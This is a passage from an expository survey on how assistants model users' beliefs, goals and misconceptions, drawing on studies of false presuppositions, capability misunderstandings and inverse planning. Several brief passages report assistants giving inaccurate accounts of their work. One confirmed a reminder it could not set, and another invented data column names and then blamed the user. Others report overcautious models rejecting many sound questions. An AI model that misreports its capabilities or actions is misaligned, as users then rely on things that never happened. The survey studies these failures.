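In a footnote, Pollack assumes that the respondent's beliefs are always complete and correct. She considers this reasonable for a system that answers questions, but says that more general conversational systems must drop this assumption and sometimes update their own beliefs. Someone who knows a mail program well can write down what its commands do, and the commands won't change during the conversation. An assistant that works on a user's files has less reason to assume its beliefs are complete and correct, because the user can change a file minutes after the assistant reads it, and the assistant's general knowledge comes from training data that may be wrong or old.

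Let p again be the statement that the shared copy of the budget has the corrected totals. When the system believes that p is false, B_S(¬p), and that the user believes p, B_S(B_U(p)), it can't tell from its records which of them is wrong. The following table shows the possible cases, using variations of the budget request.

| Who is mistaken | What is true | What the system believes | What the user believes | What would reveal it |
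|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The shared copy is yesterday's | It is yesterday's | It has the new totals | Opening the shared copy |
| The system | The user replaced the shared copy five minutes ago | It is yesterday's | It has the new totals | Opening the shared copy again |
| Neither, but the user lacks a fact | Dana's mailbox rejects large files | It rejects them | No view | The system mentioning it |
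| Neither, but the system lacks a fact | Dana needs only the summary sheet | No view | Dana needs only the summary | The system asking |
| Both, in different ways | The new version is in last year's folder | It is still on the laptop | It is in the usual folder | Searching the drive |
| Both, in the same way | The upload saved the old totals under today's date | The shared copy has the new totals | The shared copy has the new totals | Reading the totals |

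In every row, the system should infer the goal from the user's beliefs, whoever is right, but the facts determine whether sending the file will achieve that goal. In the second row, a system that assumed it was right would tell the user something false and needlessly delay the request. In the third and fourth rows, there is nothing to correct. In the last row, the user and the system agree, so comparing their beliefs can't reveal the problem.

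Users can also have wrong beliefs about the assistant itself, such as thinking that it can see files on their laptop.

### Flawed requests in real coding sessions

Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of instructions incomplete or incorrect in a study of sessions from a public dataset. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected these sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log their work with coding agents, assistants that can edit files and run commands.

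Ruan's team removed conversations that followed a repetitive template, then drew 100 at random from the remaining ones with more than eight turns. Annotators with strong software-engineering expertise read each conversation alongside the available project information and judged the user's instruction. For the 47 with a flawed instruction, they also judged where the flaw came from, whether following the instruction literally would have been enough, and what the agent did.

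| Question | Judgement | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Was the instruction sound? (100 sessions) | Complete and correct | 53 |
| | Incomplete | 24 |
| | Incorrect | 14 |
| | Both incomplete and incorrect | 9 |
| Where did the flaw come from? (47 sessions) | The user's limited view of the project | 25 |
| | The user's preferences, experience or expertise | 17 |
| | Neither | 5 |
| Could following it literally meet the real need? (47 sessions) | Not at all | 19 |
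| | Partly | 28 |
| | Fully | 0 |
| What did the agent do? (47 sessions) | Followed the instruction | 22 |
| | Asked about an ambiguity but missed the flaw | 16 |
| | Recognised the flaw and adapted | 9 |

Agents therefore recognised the flaw and adapted in 9 of 47 sessions (19.1%). The 16 sessions in the row above show that an agent can ask a question and still accept the user's mistake. For example, if a user wrongly thinks a Python package is missing, an agent that asks which version to reinstall resolves an ambiguity but misses that the package is already installed.

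The 19.1% comes from so few sessions that sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 33%. The researchers chose conversations of more than eight turns, which probably raised the share of flawed instructions, since a clear request is more likely to finish quickly. The annotators could also read what happened later, which the agent couldn't do when it received the instruction. The team's description omits the number of annotators and how often they agreed. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that developers who volunteer to publish their sessions are early adopters and may not resemble other users.

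The closest figure to a count of false beliefs is the 23 instructions that contained an error, but some of those errors were poor implementation choices rather than mistakes about the state of the project.

Baumann and colleagues used language models to label the users' messages in the full dataset, and found that users of one agent, Claude Code, objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users object for many reasons, including bad code, so these figures don't measure belief mismatches. The labelling models also gave 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so users often seem to get most of what they want, sometimes after making corrections themselves.

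### Loaded questions

A question can reveal a false belief even when the user mentions no plan. Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, worked on this in 1978 for programs that answer questions from a database. His starting point is a convention that people ask a question only if, as far as they know, it has more than one possible answer. He derives two kinds of evidence from this:

- **Presupposition.** Every direct answer to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" implies that John has weekly lessons. The person asking must think that he might.
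- **Presumption.** For "Did Sandy pass the prelims?", the answer "yes" implies that Sandy took the exams, but "no" doesn't. Someone who thought that Sandy hadn't taken them would already know that the answer was "no" and wouldn't need to ask.

A true answer can therefore leave a false belief in place, or even strengthen it. In Kaplan's example, a user asks which students failed a course in spring 1977, and the program finds none. The user asks whether anyone failed, then how many passed, and only then whether the course ran that term, which it didn't. Kaplan calls replies like the program's earlier ones stonewalling.

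His program, CO-OP, avoids them by testing parts of the question. It represents "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" as linked sets of students, grades, courses and departments. If the whole query finds nothing, the program runs each connected part as a separate query. If it finds no linguistics courses, it replies, "I don't know of any linguistics courses," which leaves open the possibility that the database is incomplete. The method needs only a database and a dictionary that links words to the database's contents, because the wording of the question shows what the user takes for granted.

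In *Living up to Expectations*, Joshi, Webber and Weischedel (1984) applied the same concern to plans. Their rule is that if a reply might lead the listener to a false conclusion, the speaker should add whatever is needed to prevent it. They consider a student who wants to drop a course, probably to avoid failing it. If the deadline for dropping has passed, "You can't drop it" is true. But the student would expect an expert to mention any alternative, so unless the adviser added that students can still switch to auditing the course, the student would wrongly conclude that there was no alternative. If the student can still drop the course but would get a failing mark on their record for doing so, the adviser should point that out too.

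Joshi and colleagues also found that a helpful reply can cause a new mistake. If a driver asks how to get to Marsh Creek on the expressway, someone who knows that Route 30 is faster may give directions for Route 30 instead. Unless they mention the change, the driver may think the directions are for the expressway. Similarly, if a user asks an assistant to reinstall a package and it fixes the Python error by switching environments instead, it should say so. Otherwise the user may go on believing that the package was missing.

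### False presuppositions that language models accept

Language models don't need Kaplan's database to recognise a false presupposition, but they often fail to challenge one. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across the five queries, and 37% to 70% when the query demanded an article.

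Some of that may be compliance rather than error, because a user can want a one-sided article without believing it. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 3 8B, on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2%, but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 76.8% to 69.8%.

The form of the request matters even when the model has the relevant knowledge. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside an ordinary work task.

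| Model | Corrected the statement alone | Corrected it inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The drop probably overstates what would happen with a single ordinary request. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. Each statement also had up to ten task versions, and the rates appear to count a model as having complied if it did so on any of them. Even so, a model's ability to correct a statement presented alone is poor evidence that it will correct the statement when asked to use it in a report. People mostly give assistants tasks, so the second column is closer to their situation.

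### True presuppositions that language models reject

A model told to check the user's assumptions may contest sound questions as well as flawed ones. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gave small open models this instruction with real questions from Reddit. The models contested 74% of the questions with false presuppositions, but also 57% of the sound ones.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested several methods on four sets of questions and found that those that caught more false presuppositions generally also rejected more true ones. To find the cause, they gave the models presuppositions that were already correctly identified and asked only whether each was true. Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 96% of the false presuppositions about cancer but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler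 factual questions, it recognised 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. The team concludes that the models tend to reject whatever they can't verify.

These errors matter more because most questions are sound. When Wang's team labelled 100 real questions to chatbots, only about 13% had a false presupposition. If π is that share, h the rate at which a checker catches false presuppositions and f the rate at which it rejects true ones, the share of its corrections that are justified is

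πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to 1,000 questions, 130 of them with a false presupposition. It is only an illustration, because the error rates come from different sets of questions.

| Checker | Justified corrections | Mistaken corrections | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models told to check (Wagner) | 96 | 496 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, cancer questions (Wang and colleagues) | 125 | 600 | 17% |
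| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, simpler facts (Wang and colleagues) | 122 | 206 | 37% |

A checker that catches 94% of false presuppositions would have to reject no more than about 14% of true ones for at least half of its corrections to be justified.

With questions weighted in this proportion, Wang and colleagues found that simply answering scored better overall than any of the checking methods. They scored a missed error and a needless correction as equally bad, which may not be right for questions about cancer. They also expect false presuppositions to be more common when lay people ask about medicine or law. All these tests used smaller or older models than the best available in late 2026, which may make both kinds of mistake less often.

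Wagner found a partial remedy in the models' internal activations. A classifier trained on them ranked a question with a false presupposition above a sound one 69% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for a classifier trained on how confident the models were in their answers. Chance is 50%. When Wagner used the first classifier to decide which questions to check, the share of challenges that were justified tripled.

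### Checking before correcting

These results suggest that an assistant should treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. An assistant with access to the user's files has an advantage over the models in these tests, because it can often look at the thing in dispute. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Identify the exact disagreement.** In the mail example, the system would need to know whether the disagreement is about Tom's job or about what file permissions do.
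2. **Compare the sources and dates of the two beliefs.** The user is usually the better source on what they did this morning, and the system on the contents of a file it has just opened. If the user could have changed something since the system last looked, the system's belief may be the outdated one.
3. **Look again.** The system should open the file or run the command, rather than rely on its memory or on how confident it feels.
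4. **Separate "false" from "not confirmed".** A search that finds no support for the user's belief doesn't show that the belief is wrong. Only evidence against it justifies a correction. If the system finds none either way, it should treat the question as open.
5. **Give the evidence with the correction.** The user can then notice if the system has checked the wrong file.

The user may reject the system's correction. In Chu-Carroll and Carberry's university adviser program, a student who wants to meet a seminar requirement asks who is teaching AI. The program believes that AI isn't a seminar course and tells the student so, but it can't remove the course from the plan until the student agrees. If the student rejects the correction, the program has to evaluate that reply as a new proposal, just as it evaluated the original plan. The program starts with the highest-level action in dispute,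 since there is no point in improving a step towards something the student can't do.

In the Python case, the assistant would first check which environment the program runs in and whether the package is installed there. If it finds the package in a different environment, it can tell the user which one and offer to run the program from there. If the package isn't in any environment, the user was right, and the assistant should install it. If the assistant can't inspect the user's computer, it can ask the user to run the check and send back the result.

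## Modelling what the user thinks the assistant knows and can do

People leave out what they think an assistant already knows, and ask for what they think it can do. Suppose a user has corrected the budget on their laptop and still has it open. They write "Send it to Dana now that the totals are right", thinking the assistant can see their screen, but it can see only the shared drive. The user hasn't said where the corrected version is because they believe the assistant is looking at it.

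Let q be "the corrected budget is the file open on the user's laptop". The assistant has no view on q, but it should attribute to the user the belief that the assistant believes q. This attribution is level 2, written as B_S(B_U(B_S(q))). The user's belief that the assistant can see the screen is level 1, because the assistant's abilities are facts about the world rather than beliefs. In practice the two beliefs occur together, since people infer what an assistant knows from what they think it can see, search or remember.

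### What users wrongly assume

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such assumptions in conversations with a free chat service from 2023 and 2024. The service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, handled only text, and couldn't open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. The team used language models to pick out likely cases from 11,429 conversations about Python programming, then reviewed them by hand. In 450 conversations, a user's request assumed that the service could do something it couldn't, and some of these contained more than one such assumption.

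| What the user supposed | Conversations | Example | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can read web pages | 221 | Write a program for the weather data at this link | The user didn't describe the data |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 | Multiply 56^79 by 9206 | The user wanted a number and got a program |
| It can run code | 84 | Run this and test whether it works | The user could mistake a guess for a test result |
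| It can produce images or sound | 62 | Draw a graph of this function | The user wanted a picture and got code |
| It remembers an earlier chat | 8 | Finish the code we were working on | The user left out what they had already agreed |
| It can act on the user's computer | 7 | Remind me to call someone in two days | The user expected an alert that would never come |
| It has current information | 6 | Update this code for the latest version | The user didn't supply the new documentation |
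| It obeys a command to clear the chat | 5 | "clear" | The user could think that it had forgotten the last task |

The counts don't show how common each mistake is. The screening missed some cases, and a user who asks for something impossible may just be testing the service.

In the weather example, the assistant invented column names, and the program failed. The assistant then told the user to make sure those columns existed in the dataset. An assistant that recognised why the user hadn't described the data would have said it couldn't open the link and asked for the column names.

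Explicit refusals of this kind appeared in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%), although the team's word search missed milder warnings. The rate was 62.9% for images and sound but 25.3% for web pages, where an assistant can more easily pretend to have complied. One assistant confirmed a reminder it could not set. Requests to read a web page came from 144 internet addresses, and 26 of these were the source of another such request in a separate conversation. Requests for images or sound came from 62 addresses, and none were repeated in a separate conversation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people learn from a failure they can see, but also that those whose requests failed visibly may have stopped using the service.

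Many current assistants can search the web, run code and keep information between chats, so users who expect these abilities are often right. But abilities differ between products, and users can turn some features off. Users can also underestimate an assistant. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) describes people who believed that an assistant's memory lasted only as long as the chat window and opened new chats to reset it. But ChatGPT can store memories about its users, which *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines. Someone who opens a new chat for a fresh opinion on a budget could therefore get one that depends on the old chat, and think it independent.

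Users who make these mistakes often also misunderstand how the assistant produces its answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses a survey in which 45% of respondents thought that an AI system answers a prompt by looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it predicts words from patterns it has learned.

### Interactive POMDPs

A system that tracks what a user thinks it knows needs a way to update nested beliefs during a conversation. One framework for this is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi set out in 2005.

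An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that can't directly see the state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and revises these probabilities as it makes observations. The model specifies what the agent can do, how each action changes the world, what the agent is likely to observe in each state, and how much reward it gets. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the agent doesn't need the whole history.

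An I-POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the state, so each possibility is a pair (s, m), where s is a state of the world and m is the model, including the agent's beliefs. At level 2, the system's model of the user contains the user's model of the system, and that innermost model contains only beliefs about the world.

When the system makes an observation o after the user's action a, it updates the probability of each pair:

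new b(s′, m′) ∝ Pr(o | s′, m′) × Σ old b(s, m) × Pr(s′ | s) × Pr(m′ | m, a)

The sum covers every earlier pair (s, m). For each one, the system works out how the world and the user's beliefs would have changed. It then gives more weight to the pairs that made the observation likely.

Planning the best action in an I-POMDP is usually far too slow, because the system would have to consider every way both parties' beliefs might develop. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, avoid most of that computation by using the framework only to track beliefs.

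### A learner that detects its teacher's misjudgement

Their program learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher. Every card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, with three possible values for each. A rule sorts the cards by one of these features. Cards with one value go in bin 1, cards with another go in bin 2, and cards with the third can go in either. For example, red cards might go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. There are 24 possible rules.

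The teacher places one card at a time, and after each card the learner says what it has worked out. The teacher ends the session when they think the learner knows the rule. If the learner doesn't know it, the session continues.

Suppose a teacher has put cards with red diamonds in bin 1 and cards with blue ovals in bin 2. The rule is obviously about colour to the teacher, but the cards fit a rule about shape just as well. Putting a red oval in bin 1 would rule out shape, but a teacher who thinks the learner has already understood has no reason to add that card.

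The learner detects the problem like this:

1. **It keeps several models of the teacher.** They differ in how far the teacher relies on two habits. One is the representativeness heuristic, which here means choosing cards that resemble the rule and overlooking those that would eliminate other rules. The other is confirmation bias, which leads the teacher to expect the learner's remarks to be about the rule they have in mind.
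2. **It compares each model's prediction with the card that the teacher places.** If the teacher goes on placing red diamonds, the models with these habits become more probable.
3. **It compares what it believes with what the teacher probably thinks it believes.** A large enough difference prompts it to say something.

With a single model of the teacher, the third step comes down to a short formula. For a feature such as "the rule is about colour", let b be the probability that the learner gives it and t the probability that the teacher thinks the learner gives it. The score is

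b × t × |b − t|

If b is 0.5 and t is 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. Level 2 needs its own entry in this case because the learner is unsure but the teacher thinks the learner is sure. If b and t are both 0.9, the score is zero, and the learner has nothing to correct. With several models, the learner weights each one by its probability. The learner speaks up if the score passes a threshold that the researchers set by experiment.

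The learner can make two kinds of statement. In a **Confidence Statement**, it tells the teacher how sure it is about one part of the rule, using "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". By default, the learner makes one after each card, about a part of the rule that it would gain a lot by settling. In an **Understanding Statement**, the learner says what the teacher seems to be trying to get across, as in "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape". It does this only when it detects a misjudgement, and adds a Confidence Statement, for example that the rule could still be about fill.

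In a simulation with a biased teacher, a learner without level 2 said only that it thought the rule was about shape. That was true, but it could encourage the teacher to believe the learner had understood. The level 2 learner added that the rule could still be about colour.

### What the 30 teachers did

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30, excluding three who misunderstood the task and two who had a software fault. Each person taught three learners. One learner used a level 2 model of the teacher. The other two had no model of the teacher, and sometimes made two Confidence Statements in a row to give as much feedback as the first. One of these did so when a level 2 learner would have spoken up, and the other did so at random.

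The researchers scored each card by how much it could teach the learner, compared with the best card available at the time. After feedback with two statements, people chose more informative cards for the level 2 learner than for either of the other two. One of those two had the same timing, so the difference came from what the level 2 learner said. Timing also mattered, since after feedback with a single statement, both learners that used the level 2 model to time their feedback got better cards than the random learner.

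People also rated the level 2 learner's feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. But there was no significant difference in how long the sessions took, how long people thought about each card, or how confident they felt that the learner had understood. They placed somewhat fewer cards with the level 2 learner, but the difference across the three learners was not significant at the usual threshold.

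Many participants said that they couldn't tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach. The task may have been too simple for better cards to save much time, since most people found a way to teach that worked with any learner. Users can misjudge an assistant in far more than two ways, and nobody can list in advance every belief they might have about it. The result is still encouraging for a narrower purpose. An assistant that says "You seem to think I have this morning's version, but I can see only yesterday's" makes the same pair of statements, and it needs to model only one belief to do so.

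### Two models of the same agent

Researchers in human-aware planning give the agent two descriptions of its task. The first contains the agent's actual starting state, the actions it can take and the goals it has received. The second contains what the user believes these to be. Pollack compared the user's and the system's beliefs about the user's own plan, whereas human-aware planning deals with a plan that the user expects the agent to carry out.

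If the agent does something that surprises the person, it can look for a difference between the two descriptions that accounts for the surprise, and explain it. Planning researchers call this model reconciliation. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a version for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records and looks for one of five explanations:

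- The robot doesn't know that kind of object.
- It knows the object but hasn't located one in the room.
- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action, but something has to happen first. To pour from a flask, for example, it has to be holding the flask.
- It can do what the user wants after all.

The user can then correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a microwave because the door is already open, and the user replies that the door is closed, the robot changes its record. The robot can therefore explain a problem without assuming that the user is the one who is mistaken.

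Besch and colleagues ran 40 test cases three times each. The system explained missing objects correctly every time, and unmet preconditions 79% of the time. Some errors came from names in the robot's database. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Accuracy on unmet preconditions rose to 92% when the team gave the model a dictionary of such names. They haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

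### The rent payment

The robot waits for the user to ask what went wrong. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) considers whether a language model can find the problem beforehand. In the paper's example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and use a credit card. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's current account, which incurs overdraft fees. The customer didn't mention the date or the card because they assumed the chatbot would pay the way they expected.

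Let G_H be the goals that the person specifies and G* everything that they want. Sikes and Sreedharan adopt a definition on which the specified goals are misaligned if the agent could carry out some sequence of actions π, from its real starting state I_R and with the real effects of its actions D_R, such that

T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊇ G_H but T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊉ G*

T gives the state that results from the actions. The definition means that the agent could do everything the person asked for and still miss something they wanted. For the rent, G_H contains only "the rent is paid", while G* also contains "by credit card" and "at the end of the month". Paying at once from the current account gets the rent paid but misses the other two goals. The definition applies even if the chatbot happens to pay correctly, because the request also allowed it to pay in other ways.

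The plan a user expects the assistant to follow is a clue to goals the user hasn't stated. If a customer thinks a chatbot will open the credit-card page, they probably care which account it uses. Similarly, a rover's plan that includes calibrating its camera suggests that someone wants a photograph, even if nobody has asked for one.

Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems, 100 in each of five standard planning domains, with tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They removed some of the person's goals from the robot's copy and added false facts to the person's picture of the starting state. They kept a problem only if the person's plan worked in that false picture and failed in reality. Each language model received both descriptions and the person's plan, and had to name all the person's goals.

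No model asked a question unless prompted to. This is weak evidence about how assistants behave in conversation, because the prompt required a final answer in a set format and there was nobody to reply. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model, DeepSeek, played the person. DeepSeek had access to the true goals and answered the questions, and the model being tested then tried again.

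The table compares prompts whose wording is almost the same apart from the answers. It gives the percentage of completed problems in which a model named every goal and no others.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
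| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Answers helped both models stack blocks, but made Qwen worse in the other four domains. One reason is that the models added goals that the person didn't have. In Rovers, Qwen did this in 5% of its attempts without answers and 34% with them. DeepSeek was also an unreliable stand-in for a person. It sometimes listed every goal, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information.

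The models were small, with openly available weights, and many runs timed out, including most of those with Llama. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the models received a complete description of what the person believed, which an assistant has to infer from a few messages. Even with that advantage, an answer to a question did not guarantee that a model would find the right goals.

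### How far people misjudge what a model knows

Users also have to judge whether an assistant's answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. In the experiments, 301 people read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

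When comparing a random right answer with a random wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

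People responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most people didn't know enough about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

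A person's estimate of an assistant's abilities also depends on what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. If an assistant handles a difficult tax question well, its user may trust it with a simpler-looking one and get a wrong answer.

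People also misjudge how well they perform with an assistant's help. In a later study described by WBUR (2026), people who used AI on 20 logic questions scored about three points higher than those who didn't, but overestimated their scores by about four points. The study measured what people think of their own performance, so it is only indirect evidence of what they think the AI knows.

An assistant can correct these estimates only as far as it can judge its own knowledge and abilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and were more overconfident on harder questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that the most accurate wasn't the best at stating its confidence, and that newer models weren't always better at it. Two of the models did better than the human tester.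 Models also have trouble predicting what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 coding tasks it would solve, though the researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning.

Even an accurate probability estimate can mislead if the assistant expresses it in words instead of numbers. Kejriwal (2026) reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, but people take it to mean about 65%. A percentage, or the reason for the doubt, would be clearer.

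### What to disclose, and when

An assistant should tell the user about its own state when the user seems to have it wrong and the mistake could change what they ask for, rely on or do next. Otherwise the information is mostly clutter. Callaghan's learner follows a similar rule. It adds an Understanding Statement only when it detects a misjudgement, partly to avoid overloading the teacher. The table applies the rule to common cases.

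| Sign of a misjudgement | What to disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| "Use the format we agreed last week", with no record of it | That it has no record of the agreement, and needs the format | Before starting work |
| "Why is this button grey?", with no image attached | That it can't see the screen, and needs a screenshot or description | Before suggesting a cause |
| "What's the latest version?", with no web access | How recent its information is | With the answer |
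| "Does this code work?", with no means of running it | That it has read the code but not run it | With the answer |
| A new chat to get a fresh opinion, with memory switched on | That it still has information from the old chat | Before giving the opinion |
| "Remind me on Friday", with no calendar or alarm | That it can't set a reminder | Immediately, because the user may rely on it |

The assistant should take facts about what it knows and can do from its actual set-up, such as the list of tools it can use and the files it has opened. A language model's general impression of itself is a poor source, since it may come from training data about other systems. O'Brien and colleagues saw assistants claim abilities they lacked, and recommend showing what an assistant can do outside the chat, for example with icons. They think it may matter more to show which common features are missing. A "no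 web access" symbol would warn users before they pasted a link, but the assistant would still need to tell them if it had failed to open a particular page.

Memory needs more care, because mentioning it can be unwelcome. In interviews with users of AI companions, *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) found that people distinguish between an assistant using what it remembers and announcing that it remembers. How the assistant uses a memory also has to suit the situation. When a user tries to close or restart a conversation, that is evidence of how much of the past they expect the assistant to bring up. An assistant that remembers a preferred date format can just use it. If it remembers that Dana was to get only the summary sheet, it should say so before sending Dana the budget, because the user may have forgotten or changed their mind.

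Sometimes the assistant can adapt to what the user believes about it instead of correcting those beliefs. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024), a dialogue system that adapted to users' expectations of it had more successful conversations than systems that didn't. If a user types "clear" and the assistant can start a new conversation, it should do so without explaining that no such command exists. If it can't, it should at least say that the earlier messages are still there. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes that models use what they know about a user to help that user understand the models better.

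The assistant can also be wrong about what the user thinks it knows. In the budget case, it might say, "I can't see your screen, and the copy on the shared drive is from yesterday. Could you upload the new one?" If the user replies, "I know, it's uploading now", they hadn't misjudged what the assistant could see. The reply is evidence that this user understands the assistant's access to files, so the assistant doesn't need to explain it again the next time they mention a file on their laptop.

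## Weighing the possible goals and deciding whether to act, ask or correct

A request can fit several goals, and how well it fits each one depends on what the user believes. An assistant can assign a probability to each combination of goal and belief, update those probabilities when the request arrives, and choose the reply with the best expected result.

Most early dialogue programs recorded a belief only as held, rejected or possible. McEleney's *Using a probabilistic belief model* (2006) explains why a system needs finer distinctions. Asking someone a question wastes a turn if they don't know the answer, so whether to ask depends on how likely they are to know it, and "possible" covers everything from 1% to 99%. If three of five earlier users knew the answer, the system can start by assuming a 60% chance that the next one does.

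### Inferring the goal and the belief together

Let g be a goal the user might have, b something the user might believe, and u what the user says. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal and a belief together, once the system has heard u:

P(g, b | u) = P(u | g, b) × P(g, b) / P(u)

P(g, b) is the prior, the probability of the combination before the request. P(u | g, b) is the likelihood, the chance that someone with that goal and that belief would say u. P(u) is the same for every combination, so it only scales the results to add up to 1. If the system also assumes that goal and belief are independent before the request, the prior splits in two:

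P(g, b | u) ∝ P(u | g, b) × P(g) × P(b)

To get the probability of a goal alone, the system adds up the results for that goal over all the beliefs the user might hold:

P(g | u) = Σ_b P(g, b | u)

A system that assumes the user shares its beliefs skips this sum and uses only its own belief as b.

The likelihood comes from a model of how people choose what to do. A common version is

P(u | g, b) ∝ exp(β × EU(u; g, b))

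where EU is how useful u looks to someone who wants g and believes b, whether or not b is true. The number β allows for carelessness. At zero, the person chooses at random, and the larger β gets, the more reliably they choose the best option. Researchers call the whole method Bayesian inverse planning, because it runs a model of planning backwards from the action to the reasons for it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, gave an early version that infers beliefs and desires together.

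### The student and the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested the method against people's judgements. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around the corner, where he finds a Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus, but it isn't there that day.

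People who watched an animation of this walk concluded that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. That truck appears nowhere in the scene, so an observer can infer that it is his favourite only by supposing that he had a false belief.

Sixteen participants watched a series of such walks and rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find in the hidden parking space. The researchers compared the ratings with the full model and three simpler ones over 73 scenarios. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

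| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes that the student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes that walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row matters most for an assistant. The model that assumed the student's beliefs were true was bound to fail on beliefs, but it also did worse on desires. The last row calls for caution because a simple rule about movement predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, though the researchers had fitted the rule's ten weights to the participants' answers. The student is also only a triangle on a screen, with no real preferences to check the guesses against. The experiment therefore shows that the model's guesses resemble people's, but not that they are right.

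### Adding words to actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to instructions. Its assistant, CLIPS, helps a person reach one of four gems in a game with locked doors and coloured keys. CLIPS works out how the person would plan to reach each gem, and a language model scores how likely the person's words are under each plan. If the person asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS picks the one that fits where they are heading. If they ask for one red key but need two, it brings both.

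Across 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used the words alone and 0.31 when it used the movements alone. People who tried the same problems averaged 0.67. Assistants that took the instructions literally needed about 55% more steps to reach the goal.

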